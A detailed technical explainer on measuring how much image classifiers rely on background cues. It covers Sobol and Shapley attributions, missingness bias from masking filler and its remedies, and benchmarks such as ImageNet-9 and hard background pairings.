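Suppose each region of the goldfinch photograph is visible half the time, independently of the other. The scores 10, 8, 5 and 1 are then equally likely. Their mean is 6, and their variance is the average squared distance from the mean, (16 + 4 + 1 + 25) / 4 = 11.5. The score averages 9 when the bird is visible and 3 when it is hidden. The variance of those two averages is 9, which is 78% of the total variance. The score averages 7.5 when the background is visible and 4.5 when it is hidden, and the variance of those averages is 2.25, or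 20% of the total. The remaining 2% comes from the interaction between the regions, because the background adds four points when the bird is hidden but only two when the bird is visible.

The shares 0.78 and 0.20 are first-order Sobol indices. If *X*ᵢ is the random visibility of region *i*, the definition is

*S*ᵢ = Var( E[*f* | *X*ᵢ] ) / Var(*f*)

where E[*f* | *X*ᵢ] is the average score for a given visibility of region *i*. The total index also includes every interaction in which the region takes part:

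*T*ᵢ = E[ Var(*f* | all regions except *i*) ] / Var(*f*)

A region's total index is the share of the output variance that remains, on average, when every other region is held fixed. In the example, the total indices are 0.80 for the bird and 0.22 for the background. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the two regions.

Computing these averages directly would take far too many runs, so Fel and colleagues use a shortcut:

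1. Draw two lists, *A* and *B*, of *N* random masks each. A mask assigns every region a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (fully visible), so a region can also be partly faded.
2. For each region *i*, copy list *A* but take the values for region *i* from list *B*. Call the copy *C*ᵢ.
3. Run the network on the photograph under every mask in *A*, *B* and all the copies.
4. Estimate the total index of region *i* as half the average squared difference between the scores for *A* and *C*ᵢ, divided by the variance of the scores for *A*.

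The masks in *A* and *C*ᵢ differ only in region *i*, so any difference in score between them comes from that region. With *d* regions, the procedure takes *N*(*d* + 2) runs. Fel and colleagues used an 11-by-11 grid and *N* = 32, so each map took 3,936 runs, or 6.4 seconds on ResNet50. They chose the masks from a sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly than random draws. On EfficientNet, a map made with 1,000 runs had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the map after 10,000 runs, compared with 0.65 for RISE. These correlations measure how quickly each method's map stabilizes, not whether the map is correct.

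Variance is never negative, so a region that lowers the class score can have as high an index as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version, which multiplies the total index by +1 if hiding that region alone lowers the score and by −1 if hiding it raises the score.

Papers define "the Sobol index of a pair" differently. Fel and colleagues count only the interaction between the two members, which is 0.02 for the bird and background. Kharyuk and colleagues, who used the same statistics to test whole-image changes, also include each member's separate effect, which makes the index 1 for the same pair.

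### Why the numbers differ

| Measure | Bird | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when hidden | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

All three rows are correct. The drops measure how much the score falls when one region is removed from the complete photograph, so they are the ones to use for predicting how the network would score this goldfinch without the feeder behind it. The Shapley values divide the whole nine-point rise above the blank image between the bird and the background, so they also account for how much the background contributes when the bird is hidden. The Sobol indices show which region causes most of the variation in the score when both are shown or hidden at random.

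A Sobol index of 0.20 for the background means that the background accounts for 20% of the variance in the score, not 20% of the score itself. On average, revealing the bird raises the score by 6 and revealing the background raises it by 3. Variance depends on the squares of these effects, so the two-to-one ratio between them becomes four to one. A moderate reliance on the background can therefore look small in a Sobol map.

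The indices also depend on how often each region is visible. If both regions were visible 90% of the time instead of 50%, the first-order indices would be about 0.84 and 0.15 for the same network. Most of the images would then be nearly complete, and the background adds less to such images.

On real photographs, a region's effect may change direction with the context. In a photograph of a stove with a fire, Nagarajan and colleagues found that adding the fire raised the "stove" score when little else was visible. When enough of the stove was already visible to give a score of 9.00, adding the fire lowered it to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still +3.60, because the average includes the many combinations in which the fire raised the score. In a photograph labelled "flagpole", adding a US flag similarly lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05, although the flag's Shapley value was +3.76.

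Nagarajan and colleagues suggest using the least core, also from game theory, alongside Shapley values. It also divides the full score among the regions, but it minimises the shortfall ε such that every set of regions *S* receives at least *v*(*S*) − ε, where *v*(*S*) is the score the set achieves by itself. The rest of the stove photograph scores well without the fire, so it must receive most of the credit, and the fire's share falls to 0.85. The flag's share falls to 1.77.

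They found 354 such regions for ResNet-50, but this number doesn't show how common the pattern is, because they had kept only candidates that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. The Shapley value of +3.60 is correct, but it doesn't mean that removing the fire from the photograph would lower the score.

### One photograph or a whole dataset

All of these methods explain one prediction at a time. A dataset-level test changes one property in many photographs, such as colour or background, and compares accuracy before and after:

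reliance = accuracy on the original images − accuracy on the changed images

The measurement takes one run per image and per version, or 100,000 runs for the whole validation set and one changed copy of it. The result describes the network's typical behaviour. In the greyscale test of Kharyuk and colleagues, for example, AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, lost 22 percentage points of accuracy, against about 14 for ResNet18 and VGG11. The test can't show whether AlexNet used colour to tell the classes apart or was simply more affected by unfamiliar images.

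Accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. Suppose that hiding the background of the goldfinch photograph lowers the goldfinch score from 10 to 8, while the strongest competing class stays at 7. The prediction is still correct, so accuracy does not change. If the competing score were 9, the same drop would cause an error. A network can therefore use the background in every photograph and lose little accuracy without it, as long as the correct class leads by a wide margin. Average accuracy can also hide opposite effects, since removing the background may correct some predictions and make others wrong.

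Single-image measures, by contrast, don't show whether a result holds for other images. Even an exact Shapley value for a bird feeder in one goldfinch photograph doesn't show how many other goldfinch photographs contain a feeder, or whether the network uses it there. To support a general claim, a researcher has to repeat the measurement on a sample of images chosen without first looking at their sensitivity maps.

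In sensitivity analysis, a *local* method changes one input and keeps the others constant, while a *global* method varies all of them together, as Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*. The terms don't refer to the number of images, so Sobol indices are a global method even when used to explain a single image.

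In their own experiment, for example, they adapted a ResNet18 to recognise welding defects, varied the brightness, rotation and tilt of one weld photograph 1,000 times, and fitted a polynomial to the network's outputs. Tilt alone accounted for 37% of the variance, brightness for 17% and rotation for 11%. The remaining 35% came from interactions, which varying one property at a time would have missed. The largest was between brightness and tilt (16%).

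Kharyuk and colleagues applied the same mathematics to ImageNet networks on a much larger scale, with up to 2.9 million altered images for one set of changes. They measured the responses of units inside the network as well as accuracy. The order in which they applied the changes had almost no effect by itself, but its total Sobol indices were high, so it mattered in combination with the other variables. The class of the photograph explained more of the variance in deeper layers. They also used Shapley values to divide the variance of a unit's response, so these can't be compared with Shapley values that divide a class score.

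A sensitivity test can also produce an effect of its own. In AlexNet, the output units most sensitive to an erased rectangle, by first-order Sobol index, were those for "screen", "television" and "monitor", although the indices were small, between 0.04 and 0.06. A blank rectangle looks rather like a screen, so part of the measured sensitivity may come from the network recognising the rectangle as an object.

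Other researchers measure sensitivity to learned concepts instead of image regions. *FACE* (2025) extracts recurring patterns from a network's internal responses and uses Sobol indices to rank them by influence on the prediction. If a pattern that resembles grass ranked high, that would suggest the classifier relies on context, though a person still has to decide what the pattern represents.

### How far arbitrary settings change a map

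Most of these methods have settings that the user must choose, often without a principled way to do so. Bansal and colleagues tested how these settings affect the maps, using 1,735 ImageNet validation images that all their networks classified correctly. They changed one setting at a time and compared the new map with a reference map by structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical pictures. The table uses the averages in the supplement to *SAM*. Meaningful Perturbation, in the last row, searches for the smallest area that destroys the prediction when blurred.

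| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: square of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Occlusion: square of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad: 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The random seed only determines which random choices the program makes, so the figures for LIME reflect only chance. Two people who run LIME with different seeds on the same network and photograph can get visibly different maps. Sampling more copies of the photograph should reduce this problem, but the maps still changed when Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies from 500 to 1,000.

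The size of the occluding square affects what is measured, because a larger square removes more of the picture. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this with a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because the network could still recognize the ball from the part left visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large squares marked an area much bigger than the ball. A good square size therefore depends on the size of the cue, which could be a small watermark or a wide stretch of sky, and the researcher may not know this in advance.

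Averages over many images hide much of this instability. Bansal and colleagues found that the seed could change an individual map while barely affecting a method's average accuracy score over the dataset. The number of superpixels in LIME did affect the averages, causing about 130 times as much variation as the seed on one common score.

Settings that make maps look cleaner can also mislead. Bansal and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels. The two networks' plain gradient maps looked quite different. As they used more noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the ordinary network's maps became more like the plain gradient maps of the specially trained one, with up to 1.4 times the original similarity. Someone who saw only the smoothed maps could conclude that the two networks use the same evidence.

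Part of the instability comes from the network. With the resistant version of ResNet-50, similarity rose to 0.98 across different numbers of copies in SmoothGrad and to 0.95 across different seeds of Meaningful Perturbation, but it fell to 0.69 across the wide range of occluding squares. The resistant network was also less accurate, at 56% on the validation set against 76% for the ordinary one.

The same problem occurs outside ImageNet. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, treats both the choice of method and the settings within a method as sources of disagreement. If a LIME map marks the feeder behind a goldfinch, it makes sense to rerun LIME with different seeds and superpixels, because a mark that then disappears was an accident of the settings.

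## What goes wrong when part of an image is removed?

Most of these methods compare a network's output with and without some part of a photograph, but a convolutional network needs a complete grid of numbers as input. To hide the feeder behind a goldfinch, a researcher has to replace the feeder's pixels with other values, and the network's filters respond to those values as they would to any other part of the image. The filler can therefore affect the output, whether it is black, grey, noise, blur or generated scenery. Researchers call the resulting error missingness bias.

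Covering part of an image with grey can cause a large error in the estimate of how much a classifier relies on that part. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a photograph of a freight car for which a ResNet-50 gave the correct class a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey patches covered the background but left the car visible. At least part of the second drop came from the grey itself, because the drop was smaller when a generative model filled the same background area with plausible scenery. The two grey results therefore do not by themselves show that the network needs the background more than the car.

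### What the filler leaves behind

Filler can also fail to remove the evidence it covers. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and filled the hole in four ways. Inception-v3, another convolutional network, classified 92.3% of the originals correctly. It still got 26.4% right with the bird blurred, 13.3% with grey filler, 8.9% with generated background and 4.4% with random noise.

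Some of these correct answers may come from the background, whose effect an experimenter would want to measure, but others come from what remains of the bird. A blurred bird keeps its colours and rough shape, and a grey one keeps its outline. Even when Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the correct class kept an average probability of 0.32, against 0.001 for a random guess. Noise isn't necessarily the cleanest filler despite its low figure, because it may also stop the network from recognising the background.

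Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how much a mask's outline alone reveals about the object it hides. They masked the labelled object in images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Then they cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which hid the same area but destroyed the outline. With black or grey filler, the outline helped most for classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks. The filler colour added to the effect, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. For some classes, including T-shirts, the network did better when a shirt-shaped mask hid the whole shirt than when the scrambled mask left parts of it visible.

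If a network still predicts "sunglasses" after a researcher has blacked them out, the researcher may overestimate how much it relies on the surrounding face, because the black filler may itself look like sunglasses. Filler can also lead a researcher to underestimate the network's reliance on context. The network often classified blacked-out prairie grouse as "black grouse", and it mistook masked bee-eaters for kites or vultures. The background in those photographs may have supported the right answer, but the filler's colour supported a different one.

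### Black squares and crossword puzzles

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough study of the problem. It compares a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ViT-S cuts the image into patches 16 pixels square and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can delete some without replacing them.

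Jain and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet validation images, each divided into 196 patches. They removed patches in random order, from most to least important, or from least to most important, using a ResNet-50 gradient map to rank importance. For the ResNet they painted the patches black, and for the transformer they dropped the corresponding tokens.

When half the patches were blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph covered with scattered black squares looks rather like a crossword. The transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes, as they should for a balanced set of images. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which suggests that the black squares did more damage than the loss of what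 they covered.

A changed prediction can still be reasonable, since a network that receives only half an animal might name a related species. Jain and colleagues therefore measured how close the new prediction was to the old one in the WordNet hierarchy. By the time they had masked a quarter of the image, the ResNet's predictions were largely irrelevant to it. In one example, the ResNet labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they hid, while the transformer labelled it as a flatworm or a sea slug.

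The same pattern appeared with VGG-16, Inception-v3 and other ResNets, and when the removed regions were filled with the average ImageNet colour or random colours instead of black. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias without removing it. The transformer was affected less than the ResNet even when its patches were painted black, and dropping the tokens improved its results further, so dropping tokens explains only part of its advantage.

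The pattern of the holes can even reverse the apparent importance of patches. Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over all amounts of black filler, from none to the whole image. The average was 34.0% when they hid the most important patches first, but only 18.1% when they hid patches at random. The important patches tend to form a single dark area, while random ones leave many small black squares scattered across the image.

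Missingness bias can also look like reliance on context. Jain and colleagues trained networks to list every object in a picture, then blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, except where they overlapped the box around another object. The ResNet's list of the other objects changed more than the transformer's. Someone who tested only the ResNet could conclude that it uses people to recognise the objects around them. That may be partly true, but an unknown share of the change comes from the black areas themselves.

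### LIME with eight filler colours

LIME works from partly hidden copies of a photograph, so any reaction the classifier has to the filler affects LIME's scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. They compared the lists of highest-scoring patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's lists agreed hardly more than random lists would.

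Few researchers would fill a hole with pure magenta, so common choices such as black and grey may agree more closely. Even so, the network and the photograph were the same each time, and only the fill colour differed. The transformer's lists agreed perfectly, but only because dropped tokens have no colour, so this agreement isn't evidence that its explanations are correct.

Jain and colleagues then checked whether the explanations identified patches that mattered. The usual test removes the highest-ranked patches and counts how many predictions change, on the assumption that a better explanation changes more of them. They tried four rankings on each network:

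- the network's own LIME explanation
- the explanation of a network with the same design, trained from a different random start
- the explanation of the other kind of network
- a random ranking

On the ResNet, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. The test removes patches by painting them black, and black squares alone are enough to change the ResNet's prediction, so it hardly matters which patches the ranking selects. The test therefore could not have detected a good map, and its result doesn't prove that the ResNet's LIME maps were as bad as random ones. The disagreement between colours is better evidence against the maps.

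Dropping tokens according to the transformer's own explanation changed the most of its predictions, followed by dropping them according to the explanation of the same model trained from a different random start. Using the ResNet's explanation or a random ranking changed very few. The comparison slightly favours the transformer's own explanation, because LIME produced it by dropping tokens, as the test did. Still, this order is what we would expect if the explanations reflect what each network uses.

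### Remedies and what they explain

One remedy is to retrain the network on images with missing patches. Jain and colleagues did this with the ResNet-50, blacking out half the patches of each training image, which took about 20 hours on four graphics cards. Its predictions then changed much less when they removed patches, and its LIME explanation did better than the other three. However, the retrained network has different weights and may use different cues. Training on half-hidden birds, for instance, could teach a network to rely more on the background. So even if the explanation is correct for the retrained network, it may not hold for the original.

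Developers often paste grey rectangles onto training images to improve accuracy, so some networks have already been trained on images with missing regions as part of their ordinary training. For such a network, grey is a reasonable filler, and the explanation does apply to the original network. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that one such ResNet-50 tolerated large grey areas well, but its predictions for sunglasses and megaliths still depended on the shape of the mask.

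Dropping tokens explains the behaviour of the original transformer, and retraining it with missing patches barely changed that behaviour. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the technique to look for spurious features, and gives examples of masked photographs that transformers classify correctly but a ResNet-50 does not. The method is coarse because it removes a whole patch even when the cue covers only a corner of it. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the network could in principle still detect the outline of the hole. The method can't be used on a convolutional network, and a finding about ViT-S doesn't show which features a ResNet-50 uses.

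Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking, a counterpart for convolutional networks. It carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before applying each filter, it fills a narrow rim of the hole with averages of the visible values next to it, so that the filter doesn't respond to a sharp edge. It then discards every output that depends only on the hole, and the final average includes only the remaining cells. A ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with half the patches removed at random. Averaged over all amounts of masking, accuracy was again lower when the most important patches were removed first (48.4%) than when random patches were (57.7%).

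Layer masking keeps the network's original weights and gives the original output when nothing is hidden. But for a masked image, it performs a calculation that the network never performs in normal use. Layer masking made LIME maps overlap more with the labelled object, but more overlap doesn't make the maps more faithful if the network relies on the background.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hole with plausible content, without changing the network being tested. The result explains the original network as long as the new content lacks the removed cue. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a model asked to replace a dog's snout may paint another snout. For the same reason, a generative model trained on ImageNet might replace a bird feeder with another feeder.

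Agarwal and Nguyen found that their inpainting model removed birds convincingly but failed when they kept the bird and asked for a new background. It pasted feathers and beaks into the scenery, which makes it unsuitable for testing a classifier's reliance on the background. It also took 0.2 seconds per image, so an occlusion map with 4,356 positions takes almost 15 minutes.

The output of newer models still needs checking. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used one such model to erase dogs from photographs to make new backgrounds. They generated three versions of each photograph, kept the one in which a detector found the least trace of an animal, and rejected that version too if the trace was still too strong.

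In March 2026, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, proposed correcting the network's output instead. Their method, MCal, takes the list of class scores *z* and replaces it with

*Wz* + *b*

where *W* is a table of weights and *b* a list of constants. A program chooses both so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the complete one. The network itself stays frozen, and the method needs only its scores. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each amount of masking.

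One way to measure missingness bias is to compare how often a network predicts each class on masked and on complete images, with zero meaning no difference. For a transformer on chest X-rays, the bias was 0.170 without a remedy, 0.150 when the transformer ignored the masked patches, 0.027 after retraining and 0.009 with MCal. The small gain from ignoring patches fits poorly with the results of Jain and colleagues, and suggests that their remedy may not work equally well on every kind of image.

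Sridhar and colleagues' image experiments used only transformers and medical data, not convolutional networks on ImageNet. With a thousand classes, *W* would contain a million numbers, and they warn that a correction that large can overfit. MCal is also trained to restore the prediction for the complete image even when the mask covers the object, so it may hide a real loss of evidence along with the bias. A map made with MCal explains the original network and the correction together.

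For an existing ResNet, the best options are layer masking and carefully checked inpainting, because neither changes the model's weights or output. They fail in different ways, so if the class score drops with both, the filler is unlikely to be the cause.

### Removing a cue inside the network

Another way to avoid artificial filler is to replace a cue with values that the same network computed from a real alternative. Wang and Lu did this to find out for how many layers a cue's effect stays at the cue's location.

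They started with pairs of images that differ only in one cue, such as a bird on water and the same bird on land, and ran the network on both. At one layer, they took the values at the cue's location from the second run and copied them into the first. The rest of the network then ran as usual. They repeated this separately for each layer and calculated a withdrawability score:

*W*ₗ = (original score − score after replacement at layer *l*) / (original score − score without the cue)

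Both differences use the score of the class that the network predicted for the original image. Suppose a new background lowers the goldfinch score from 10 to 8. If replacing the background's values at an early layer gives a score of 8.2, withdrawability there is 1.8 / 2 = 0.9, and the replacement has removed almost all of the background's effect. If the same replacement at a later layer gives 9.7, withdrawability is 0.15, and most of the effect at that layer comes from values at the bird's location.

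Wang and Lu used composite images, in which the object and its background come from different photographs. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on each dataset and kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the class score by at least 0.5. They called a cue locked in once its withdrawability was 0.2 or less at three successive measuring points. Depth runs from 0 at the first measuring point to 1 at the last.

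| Images | ResNet-50: pairs with lock-in | Median depth | ViT-B/16: pairs with lock-in | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 90.8% | 0.61 | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars (cars with a background and a second object) | 86.2% | 0.66 | 89.4% | 0.62 |
| ImageNet-9 (ImageNet objects in nine broad groups) | 83.8% | 0.67 | 87.1% | 0.63 |

In ResNet-50, a depth of 0.67 is around the eleventh of 16 blocks of layers. Wang and Lu also measured what share of the difference between the two runs lay at the cue's location. This share fell before withdrawability did in 77% to 88% of the pairs where they could compare the two measures. The cue's traces had therefore begun to spread, even though replacing the original location still removed most of the effect.

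The paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", refers to removal at a later layer. Removing the cue from the photograph still removes its whole effect, which is the denominator of the score.

Some spreading is inevitable, because each cell in a later layer depends on a larger area of the photograph. Wang and Lu therefore repeated the test, replacing wider areas, including areas matched to what each cell can respond to. Lock-in came later but remained common. Replacing random locations, or swapping one water background for another, did not reproduce the pattern. When they used a different substitute background, the images that had locked in early still tended to do so, with a rank correlation of 0.79 over 2,312 pairs. The exact depth of lock-in depends on the mask and the substitute, so it isn't a fixed property of the network.

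The result is surprising for backgrounds, which often fill most of the picture, because it means that replacing most of a layer's grid can leave the prediction nearly unchanged. The few cells over the object already carry the background's influence. The experiment is worth repeating on ImageNet networks without the further training. The method also requires a mask of the cue, so it can only test cues that someone has already thought of.

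This matters for Grad-CAM because it uses the last convolutional layer, which lies well beyond the median lock-in depth. A ResNet only averages and adds up that layer's cells to get the class score, so withdrawability there is the share of the background's effect that passes through cells at background locations. If withdrawability is 0.2, 80% of the background's effect passes through cells over the bird, and Grad-CAM will attribute that 80% to the bird.

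Wang and Lu warn that an attribution map may keep highlighting a cue's location after that location has stopped controlling the prediction, though they did not test such maps. A network could rely heavily on the feeder even if a late-layer map marks only the goldfinch. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the feeder in the photograph and run the whole network again.

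## How much do the classifiers depend on the background?

Networks trained on ImageNet recognise most objects on mismatched backgrounds, but they make more mistakes than on matching ones. In the best-known test, a ResNet-50 lost 6 percentage points of accuracy when the background no longer indicated the correct class. A ResNet-50 trained on nine broad classes lost more than twice as much. The loss is far larger for a few combinations, such as an airplane in front of a building. Most of these figures come from composite images, and pasting an object onto a new background itself causes errors, so the measured loss depends heavily on the comparison the researchers chose.

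### Nine classes in eight versions

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2017), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, covered the objects in ImageNet photographs with black rectangles, and AlexNet still classified some of the images correctly. The rectangles themselves also affect the classifier's output, and a test without objects can't show how much the background matters when the object is visible.

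Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, addressed both problems with a dataset called ImageNet-9. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. Besides the original photographs, there are seven altered versions:

- three without the object, which they covered with a black rectangle, a black silhouette or strips copied from the rest of the photograph
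- one with the object alone on black
- three with the object on a new background, taken from an image of the same class, of a random class, or of the next class in a fixed order

The researchers traced the objects with a program called GrabCut and removed bad cut-outs from the test images by hand. They made the new backgrounds from the copied strips, so no second object remained in the picture. They avoided generative models because these might have added new clues to the class when filling the gap.

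### The background gap

Xiao and colleagues measure a network's dependence on the background with one subtraction:

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

The first term uses composites rather than the original photographs because cut-outs have rough edges and often keep a thin rim of the old background, and either can cause an error. Both kinds of composite have these defects, so the subtraction largely cancels their effect and leaves the effect of changing the class associated with the background.

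The table shows the calculation for two ResNet-50 networks. One learned ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, and the other learned only the nine broad classes, using all the ImageNet photographs in those classes.

| Training | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

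Both networks lose about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but the middle column makes them look unequally dependent on the background. When the background still comes from the right class, the ImageNet network has already lost 13.9 of its 19.9 points, while the nine-class network has lost only 6.4.

The gap probably understates how much the ImageNet network uses backgrounds. A same-class background for a goldfinch can come from a photo of any of 52 kinds of bird, so the goldfinch may end up on the open sea. If the network then fails because of the sea, the error is counted in the first loss, as if pasting had caused it. The 6.0 gap therefore covers only what a background reveals about the *broad* class.

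The other ImageNet-trained networks had gaps between 7.8 and 13.6 points, and the networks trained on nine classes had gaps between 12.6 and 22.0, with AlexNet the highest. Nobody has explained why training on all of ImageNet reduces the gap. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced it by only 2.3 points, although Xiao and colleagues had suspected that having to tell similar classes apart makes a network rely on the object. Training on more images of the same classes hardly changed the gap either.

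### Backgrounds alone, and the worst backgrounds

A network trained only on backgrounds can correctly classify 40% to 50% of the original photographs, compared with 11% by chance. This shows that the backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that an ordinary network uses it. On images with the object replaced by copied strips of background, the nine-class ResNet-50 scored 43.6% and the ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. The ImageNet network may have scored lower partly because it has a thousand classes and can give an answer outside the nine groups.

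Some of this accuracy comes from the area covering the object rather than from the scenery. Xiao and colleagues trained another network only on objects against black, and it got about 23% of the background-only images right. It had never seen a background, so it was presumably using the size of the covered area, which suggests how big the object was. The object's outline helps even more. The nine-class ResNet-50 scored 34.0% when a black rectangle covered the object and 55.8% when the black area had the object's shape.

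Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. One background from an insect photograph made a nine-class ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These are worst cases from a search through many backgrounds, so they show that a background can override a visible object but don't show that it usually does.

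The claim that 35% of the images "require" their background is easy to misread. The figure is the share of images that a network trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 set classified correctly with the original background but misclassified with a random one. This comparison lacks the same-class control. The network's accuracy was 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% with same-class backgrounds and 53.6% with random ones, so more than a third of the loss occurred even when the background came from the same class. Its background gap, the 20.2-point difference between the last two figures, is a safer estimate.

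Among the networks Xiao and colleagues compared, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they tended to have smaller gaps. These findings are compatible because a better network can extract more information from the background and still give the object more weight when the two are associated with different classes.

### One set of hard backgrounds for forty classifiers

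Searching for each network's worst background gives every network a different test, so the scores aren't comparable. Li (November 2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, asked whether backgrounds that are hard for some classifiers are also hard for others. The paper provides the most recent and most carefully controlled evidence on the question.

Li used eight kinds of object (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and eight kinds of background (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds). Both came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, instead of ImageNet. Each pairing gives every object a different background, so there are 40,320 possible pairings. Li scaled every object to the same size, placed it in the centre, and counted an answer as correct if the classifier ranked the right object above the other seven.

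The 40 classifiers, all trained to recognise ImageNet's classes, included convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. Li split them into two halves with similar ranges of ImageNet accuracy and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the first half on 6,400 composites, 100 for each of the 64 combinations.
2. Find the pairing on which this half has the lowest average accuracy, and fix it as the hardest pairing.
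3. Run the second half on the hardest pairing and on 200 random pairings.
4. Repeat the comparison with objects and backgrounds from 1,600 new photographs.

Every pairing shows the same cut-outs and backgrounds equally often, and only the combinations differ. So a difficult snow scene or a badly cut-out dog appears in the random pairings too.

Li also tested whether pasting itself affects each classifier by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings, which alters the image only through blending and a slight loss of sharpness. Li excluded a classifier if its number of correct answers on 800 such images changed by more than eight. On the new photographs, 14 of the 20 classifiers in the second half passed. The check measures only the net change, so a classifier could gain and lose many correct answers and still pass.

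For those 14 classifiers, average accuracy fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest one, a drop of 6.6 points. Resampling the photographs gave a lower bound of 4.2 points for the drop, above the 3 points Li had set in advance as the smallest drop that would count. Excluding the other classifiers made little difference, since the drop was 6.5 points for all 20 when Li compared the hardest pairing with the average of all 64 combinations. A third set of photographs gave a similar result.

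This conclusion depends on the new photographs. The drop was larger on the first set, at 7.4 points, but Li had searched all 40,320 pairings on those same images. The worst result among so many pairings is partly due to luck, so it overstates the true drop. Adjusted for the search, the lower bound was only 1.3 points.

Li's 6.6 points and the 6.0 of Xiao and colleagues measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. Xiao and colleagues' background gap compares a suitable background with a random one, while Li compares a random background with a bad one. Li also identified the easiest pairing, on which the same classifiers reached 57.7%. The choice of pairing can therefore change accuracy by 14 points with the same objects and backgrounds.

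### Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea

Two of the eight combinations account for 4.6 points of Li's 6.6-point average drop. On the new photographs, accuracy was 22.9 points lower for airplanes on buildings than for airplanes on random backgrounds, and 13.9 points lower for trucks on the sea than for trucks on random backgrounds. When Li removed both objects and both backgrounds, the hardest pairing of the rest lowered accuracy by about 3 points, with a lower bound under 1. Accuracy was slightly higher for cars on clouds, an implausible combination, than for cars on random backgrounds.

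An unfamiliar scene can't be the whole explanation. In COCO, 37% of the photographs with airplanes also show a building, while only 2% of those with trucks show the sea. However, these classifiers weren't trained on COCO, and airplanes may appear with buildings less often in ImageNet.

Li also compared every background with plain grey. For the classifiers used to choose the pairing, buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51.3 points, grass by 44.1, and sky by only 5.5. No background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than 2.1 points. This difference may partly arise because any of 118 ImageNet classes counts as a correct answer for "dog", but only one does for "airplane".

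In Li's test, no background clearly raised accuracy above the level on grey, not even sky behind an airplane. Backgrounds that suited another object better lowered accuracy. This is consistent with the finding that backgrounds contain useful information, because Li's objects were large, central and complete, which left little for the background to add.

Weaker classifiers lost more, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between ImageNet accuracy and the size of the drop on the new photographs. VGG-16 lost 11.5 points and DenseNet-121 lost 9.0, while the stronger FocalNet-B lost 1.8. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet also lost more than those trained with additional data. Explanation methods are often tested on older convolutional designs such as VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, so the classifiers in those studies may rely on the background more than current ones do.

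### Noise on the object or on its surroundings

Researchers can also leave the scene in place and make part of it harder to see. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs with a mask for every object. RIVAL10 has ten classes, each made from two ImageNet classes. They kept each network's learned layers fixed and trained only a new final layer for the ten classes. Every network then reached more than 90% accuracy.

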